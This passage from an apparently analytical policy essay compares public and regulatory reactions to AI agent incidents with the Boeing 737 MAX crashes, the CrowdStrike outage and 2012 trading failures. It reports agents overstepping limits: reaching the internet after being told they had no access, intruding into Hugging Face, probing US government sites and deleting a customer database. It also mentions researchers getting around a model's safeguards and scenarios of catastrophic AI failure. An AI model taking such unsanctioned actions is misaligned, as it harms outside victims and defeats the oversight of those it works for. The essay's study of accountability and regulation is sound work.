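Incidents in outside tests of OpenAI's models are a slightly better comparison, because the developer is the same. On August 4 OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had seen them reach the internet after being told they had no access. A misconfiguration and a security flaw had made this possible. Britain's AI Security Institute reported two further unsanctioned actions by agents using an OpenAI model. These cases also got less attention than the Hugging Face intrusion, but officials did not ignore them despite the plain description. Casar and the other 28 members put the misconfiguration case in the same letter as the intrusion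 and called neither ordinary.

### Other causes of the reaction

Several features of the Hugging Face intrusion, apart from how it was described, could have prompted an official response. The table compares the intrusion with PocketOS and with Anthropic's four incidents.

| | Hugging Face | PocketOS | Anthropic's test incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims outside the company using the agent | Yes | Yes, rental firms and drivers | Yes |
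| Resembled a crime | Yes | Barely; the agent used a valid token | Yes |
| Developer's description | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | No known statement | Misconfiguration and reckless models |
| Known scale | About 700 agents over several days | One request | Four separate incidents |
| Enforcement by a government | California's investigation and lawsuit | None known | None known |

An outside victim can't be a sufficient cause, since all three cases had one. The type of victim may still have mattered. Hugging Face had the expertise to reconstruct the attack, and the public took its word for what had happened. It also went to law enforcement. The founder of a small software company could have done that too, but with much less effect.

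Apparent illegality is a more plausible explanation. Officials have agencies, laws and established terms for hacking, but none of these for an agent that misuses a valid token. However, Anthropic's incidents also resembled hacking and led to no known enforcement. Federal computer crime law requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to break in. This may help explain why the only known case is a civil one about business practices. The FBI declined to comment, and nobody has announced criminal charges.

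The growing power of AI models had alarmed Washington before July. Anthropic's model Mythos, introduced in April, worried intelligence officials and financial regulators because it was so good at finding security flaws. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version with more safeguards, after Amazon researchers found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it had to suspend access for everyone. The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face incident might not lead to regulation on its own, but came shortly after several other "wake-up moments".

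The export controls count against the small-harm explanation, because the government used a binding power within days of learning about a risk to national security, although nobody had reported any damage. However, it took no comparable step against OpenAI in July, when the harm was real. One reason may be that export controls restrict foreigners' access to a model, which would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in its own laboratory.

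The effect of the employees' warnings in September is harder to separate from that of the intrusion. Congress was most active two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the warnings contributed a good deal to that activity. They involved no new damage, only a more frightening account of where AI was heading from people with inside knowledge. This supports the general claim that descriptions affect officials. It is weaker support for the claim that a developer's description of one incident affects them, because the warnings were not about a particular fault.

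Officials may also have reacted more strongly because agents had accessed their own systems. In late September, UNN's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI вийшли з-під контролю і проникли на сайти уряду США* relayed the news that OpenAI's models had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, without reaching non-public data, and had tried to enter the Education Department's website. The White House accord followed within days. The news can't have prompted the meeting, which was already in preparation by September 15, but it may have made the companies more willing to sign.

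The election calendar gave candidates a reason to talk about AI and congressional leaders a reason to put off voting. The recess did not affect the California attorney general's lawsuit, which did not require a vote.

### What the explanations gain and lose

California sued over five datasets and some credentials, which weakens the small-harm explanation as far as enforcement is concerned. A defender can reply that the harm was not small, because the intrusion showed what such agents could do to anyone. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original claim, since what people learn from an event depends partly on how it is described.

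The intrusion favors the framing view only modestly, because officials may have seen the harm as large. In the earlier calculation, which used invented probabilities, action after a small, alarming harm was ten-to-one evidence for the framing view, but that ratio depends on everyone agreeing that the harm was small. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance that officials saw this harm as large, and that the chance of action in that case is 60% on both views. The probability of action is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36 on the framing view and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.144 on the small-harm view, a ratio of 2.5 to one. If the chance that officials saw the harm as large is one in two, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to one.

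Congress passed no law after the intrusion, which is consistent with the small-harm explanation. It is harder to reconcile with the framing explanation, because officials had heard the words "unprecedented", "rogue" and "loss of control" for months from the developer and from senators of both parties. Johnson worried about losing to China, and Trump denied the larger danger altogether. Neither gave as his reason that the problem was a bug somebody had fixed.

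Johnson's remark that companies can police themselves still supports a narrower version of the framing explanation, in which developers' standing as Stone's "fixers" protects them from regulation. An alarming label doesn't necessarily take away that standing. Johnson left the repair to the companies without anyone having to call the problem small, and the White House accord did much the same.

The political-conditions explanation gets the most support at the federal level. Bills existed, and two had sponsors from both parties within days or weeks of the intrusion, but they lacked a majority, and a hostile president and a congressional recess stood in their way. In California, an official who had the power to act alone did so.

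But California had the same attorney general and Unfair Competition Law when Replit's agent wiped Lemkin's data in 2025 and when a Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026. Replit and the company behind Cursor are both based in California, and Crane had publicly accused Cursor of misleading its customers. California sued in neither case. The state needed legal power to respond as it did, but that power can't explain the difference between these cases. The difference must come from the events themselves, how people described them, or the greater alarm about AI by the autumn of 2026.

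## Whether larger failures can be explained away as bugs

No AI agent is publicly known to have caused a disaster, so the best evidence about large harms that were described in reassuring terms comes from ordinary software. Boeing, the security company CrowdStrike and several stock-market firms each blamed a major failure on a repairable software fault. Binding rules followed the failures at Boeing and in the stock market, but not the one at CrowdStrike.

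### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The plane was a 737 MAX, a Boeing model that had entered passenger service 17 months earlier. Its flight computer ran a program called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On this flight the sensor was wrong, and MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

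Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX flight manual with the approval of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, so most of the plane's pilots had never heard of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs what happened next from about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote the report, and it reads like a case against Boeing and the FAA, but much of it quotes their own documents.

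On November 6, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that directed pilots to existing procedures for a faulty sensor, and the FAA issued an emergency directive to the same effect the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from a draft, and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the program to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for information.

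On November 27, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official called MCAS "just a little bit of software", and the company expected to finish a fix in "maybe six weeks-ish". Boeing also argued that trained pilots were part of the system and would take over if MCAS failed. Under that argument, the crew was responsible for containing the fault. Similarly, when an agent deletes someone's database, advice about backups makes that person responsible for limiting the damage.

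The FAA had numbers that could justify waiting for a fix. In December its staff estimated that, without one, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They expected the fix by July 2019. For a planned fleet of 4,800 planes, each flying for 30 years, 15 crashes is one crash per 9,600 plane-years. At that rate, the chance that any of the 387 planes in service by March would crash in the seven months before the expected fix was roughly one in forty.

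This estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. If only 90 in 100 did, the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in five. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real plane. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about this result.

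On February 14, 2019, the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two senior members of Congress, and the agency described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". On March 10, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157 people on board.

Even then, the FAA took three days to ground the plane. On the evening of March 12, its acting head said a review had found "no systemic performance issues". China, Britain, France and several other countries had already grounded the plane, and over 40 eventually did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. On the morning of March 13, Boeing showed Bahrami that the flight paths of the two planes matched. A part from the Ethiopian wreckage was also in the position that allows MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.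 Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites the wreckage and newly refined satellite data as signs of a possible shared cause.

The fixable-bug account lasted 135 days, during which Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes. It persisted after the first crash killed 189 people and after the press covered MCAS in November, and ended only when a second plane crashed in the same way. People could attribute one crash to a bad sensor, poor maintenance or the crew, but two similar crashes pointed to the design.

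The FAA still issued a binding directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. Because the agency accepted Boeing's view of the problem, it told pilots how to cope with the fault and let the plane keep flying. An official who believes a failure was a bug may therefore still write a weak rule.

After the Ethiopian crash, Congress passed a stronger law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, in December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the act required major changes to how the FAA certifies airliners, including how much of the work it lets manufacturers do themselves. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Comprehensive Aircraft Certification Reform Legislation Advances to President’s Desk*, Roger Wicker, then the committee's Republican chairman, said his colleagues had drafted the bill "in direct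 response" to information from the crashes.

Outside investigators kept attention on the subject for those 21 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) notes that the transportation secretary asked the department's inspector general for an audit on March 19, 2019, nine days after the Ethiopian crash. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-579* lists several more expert reviews, including one by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents.

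### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its security software. The update disabled 8.5 million of them, which was under 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). Many belonged to organizations that other people depend on. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that the outage canceled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, and that it also canceled surgeries and disrupted emergency call centers.

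The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. That is about 95,000 times the largest published figure for an agent mishap, $57,000.

The cause was an ordinary bug. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, the update made the program look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, which crashed the computer. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike then added checks and began releasing such updates in stages.

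On July 22, lawmakers asked CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, to testify. The company replied that Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, was the appropriate witness, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). Meyers appeared before a subcommittee on September 24. ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage* quotes him as saying, "We let our customers down." CrowdStrike insisted that its revised procedures would now catch a similar mistake (Fox, *CrowdStrike all but assures Capitol Hill*). As of the day of the hearing, lawmakers had scheduled no further hearings, according to Axios' *CrowdStrike heads to Capitol Hill in first hearing on global outage* (2024).

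No binding rule is known to have followed the outage. The British government had announced a cybersecurity bill two days before it, and the European Union had adopted its rules on banks' technology suppliers in 2022, so neither was a response.

This outcome is hard to attribute to the fixable-bug account, because nobody had played the event down. In Fox's report, the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee calls it a catastrophe of cinematic proportions, and CrowdStrike accepted the blame. The United States lacked an agency with authority over security software. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could advise CrowdStrike on testing but could not require it.

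The Transportation Department had authority over airlines, so it opened an investigation into how Delta had treated stranded passengers. Delta put its losses at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. The government was therefore investigating one of the victims, while the supplier faced a private lawsuit. One would expect a government to respond this way to a small commercial loss, but this loss was in the billions, so the size of a loss is evidently not enough on its own to lead to a rule.

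### The trading failures that did produce a rule

In 2012, three software failures disrupted American stock trading within five months. On March 23, the exchange operator BATS tried to list its shares on its own exchange, and a fault drove their price from about $15 to less than a cent in seconds. On May 18, Nasdaq's system malfunctioned while setting the opening price of Facebook's shares, and more than 30,000 orders got stuck for over two hours. On August 1, a technician at the brokerage Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes.

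Each company correctly blamed a technical fault. Knight's chief executive called its failure a software bug, although a very large one. Nasdaq's managers had also treated the problem with the Facebook listing as a bug while it was happening. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, they did not understand the cause but went ahead with trading because they expected to fix the problem by removing a few lines of code. Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty.

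The SEC proposed Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity in March 2013. That August, another fault stopped trading in all Nasdaq-listed shares for about three hours, and the SEC adopted the rule in November 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading platforms to test their systems, maintain backups and tell the SEC about serious faults immediately, with a written report within 24 hours. They must also summarize minor disruptions every quarter. Those summaries let the SEC notice patterns across separate faults, but officials had no similar reports on agent mishaps.

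Nobody had died, and nobody disputed that bugs were the cause. The SEC's own findings confirmed that the causes were fixable bugs, but it wrote a rule anyway, which counts against the framing explanation. The SEC was already responsible for the reliability of exchanges' software, so an exchange that blamed a bug was admitting to a failure the SEC was supposed to address. A regulator without that responsibility could have treated the bug as someone else's problem.

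The SEC had also been reviewing exchanges' systems under a voluntary program since around 1990, so it had practices it could turn into requirements and staff who knew the technology.

The rule did not cover brokers, so Knight, which lost the most in 2012, was exempt. The SEC did fine Knight $12 million under an older rule on market access. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the newer rule to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 under new leadership.

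### What decided the three cases

| | 737 MAX | CrowdStrike | Trading failures | A large AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 346 in two crashes | None confirmed | None | Possible |
| Repetition | Yes, two similar crashes | No | Yes, at several companies | Likely, but perhaps in different models or products |
| Outside investigators | Yes | Only a congressional hearing | Yes, SEC staff | Some, but no permanent accident investigator |
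| Access to records | Yes, including internal emails | Mostly what the company released | Yes | Detailed logs, mostly in the developer's hands |
| Agency with power to act | Yes, the FAA | None over the product | Yes, the SEC | Depends on the country and industry |
| Binding rule | Grounding in 2019, statute in 2020 | None known | SEC rule in 2014 | |

The trading failures led to a binding rule although nobody died, and the 189 deaths in the Lion Air crash were not enough to ground the 737 MAX. Both cases that led to strong rules involved repeated failures and an agency with power to act, and CrowdStrike's outage involved neither. Three cases are too few to tell which factor mattered more. However, the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash but didn't until the Ethiopian crash, so power without repetition was not enough in that case.

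A large AI failure would probably happen more than once, because the same model runs in thousands of places and every copy has the same flaws. But if the copies fail on the same day, people may count that as one event, as they did when 8.5 million computers crashed in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. AI developers also replace their models every few months, so a company could truthfully say it had retired the faulty version. Boeing could not do that with planes that airlines expected to fly for decades.

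The records might be excellent, since an agent's logs can include every command it ran and often the reasoning it wrote beforehand, which is more than a flight recorder captures about a pilot. Access is the weak point. Government investigators take charge of the recorders after a plane crash, but until California served a subpoena, the public depended on the victim's reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion and on what OpenAI chose to release.

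Whether an agency could act would depend on where the failure happened. If an AI agent disabled a stock exchange or an airliner's controls, the failure would fall under a regulator that can already demand changes. If it wiped records at thousands of ordinary offices, US agencies would have about as little power to act as they had after the CrowdStrike outage. The European Union is better placed because its AI Office can enforce the duty of leading model providers to report serious incidents. California's law might not help much even if losses reached $5 billion, because its financial threshold covers property damage, and lost business may not count.

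### Whether alarming incidents lead to action

Writers on AI safety use the term *warning shot* for an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. They disagree about whether such incidents would lead governments to act and whether governments would act without them.

Some hold that an incident persuades only people who are already prepared to see it as a warning. They have to recognize it quickly as a bad sign, and it has to point to a next step. In one imagined scenario, an AI system kills thousands of intensive-care patients because it has decided that this would reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals report the deaths separately, and early explanations include a power cut and a bad firmware update. By the time an investigation finds the real cause, much of the public has moved on. On this view, campaigners should explain the danger before anything happens, because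 an unexplained disaster will mostly cause confusion.

Others hold that a disaster isn't needed. They think most people would care but haven't been paying attention, so a smaller event such as the Hugging Face intrusion, or even a public statement by experts, can be enough. They also consider plane crashes and terrorist attacks a poor comparison. Politicians could usually wait for such events without risking their own lives, whereas advanced AI might kill everyone, including them. A government that understood this would treat AI as it treats the threat of war. Their example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognized before anyone had detonated one.

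The 737 MAX fits the view about prepared readers only until the Ethiopian crash on March 10, 2019. Pilots and journalists knew about MCAS by mid-November 2018, but the FAA still saw the first crash as a single accident with a repair on the way. After the second, regulators in dozens of countries grounded the plane within three days. They didn't need a theory about dangerous automation, because two nearly new planes of the same model had crashed soon after takeoff. Preparation did matter in another sense, since they all already had the authority to ground planes.

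CrowdStrike's outage also suggests that an incident can fail to lead to regulation even when the public understands its cause. The public knew within hours that a software update was responsible, but the government had no obvious next step, whereas the SEC did in 2012 and the FAA did in 2019. Of the three conditions for a persuasive incident, the cases best support the need for an obvious next step.

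The SEC's rule, which followed financial losses alone, gives some support to the view that regulation doesn't require a disaster. The export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026 support it more strongly, because nobody had reported any damage. But the FAA's risk estimate is strong evidence against it, because in December 2018 the agency had a written forecast of 15 crashes from its own staff and still let the plane keep flying.

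One possible reply is that the forecast may have reached too few people, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish which senior officials had seen it. Another is that it did not suggest a danger to any particular official. Members of Congress fly often, but a one-in-forty chance of a crash somewhere in the world is a negligible risk to any one passenger. A believable threat to everyone might well have a different effect, and none of these cases tests that.

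The nuclear example is less encouraging than it sounds. The governments that recognized the bomb's power before 1945 responded by trying to build one. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima.

### From small mishaps to large failures

The agent mishaps are a reasonable guide to how people would first respond to a large AI failure, because those responses don't depend much on the size of the harm. The developer would probably name a narrow cause and announce a fix, and somebody would question whether the user had taken enough precautions, as Boeing questioned the pilots' actions.

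Small mishaps are a poor guide to how officials would respond to larger failures. There is no sign that anybody in government asked whether the company's account of the Replit deletion was right, because so little was at stake. Since nobody tested the account, its survival is little evidence that it would have withstood scrutiny. After hundreds of deaths, families sue, foreign governments want answers and investigators demand records. Officials let a deleted database pass as a bug, but they might not let a disaster pass as one. Even then, regulation would not be certain, given what happened after the CrowdStrike outage.

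The 737 MAX is the most serious objection to this caution. The Lion Air crash killed 189 people, Indonesian investigators began work at once, and the FAA could have grounded the plane at any time. Even so, the crash was still explained as the result of a fixable bug. If that explanation can persist under those conditions, perhaps the small AI agent mishaps were a fair indication of how larger failures would be explained.

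The objection is right that a large AI failure could easily pass as a bug for the first few months, even with a capable regulator watching. But it is wrong about what comes later. After the Ethiopian crash, that kind of explanation collapsed within three days, and Congress changed the law the following year. Nobody could have predicted that collapse from the lack of reaction to small software faults, which airlines and manufacturers also deal with all the time.

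But the first few months after a large failure may matter more for AI than they did for aviation. The Ethiopian crash killed 157 people, but regulators were still able to learn from it. Some AI safety writers fear that a first large AI failure could be followed by one that leaves regulators no chance to learn, and aviation and stock trading provide no evidence on whether they are right. If they are right, a law passed after the second failure would be too late, and any claim that the first was only a bug would have to be scrutinized before the second happened. The FAA's forecast and Boeing's simulator result both existed before the Ethiopian crash, but apparently nobody outside the two organizations had seen either, and no rule required the organizations to disclose them.
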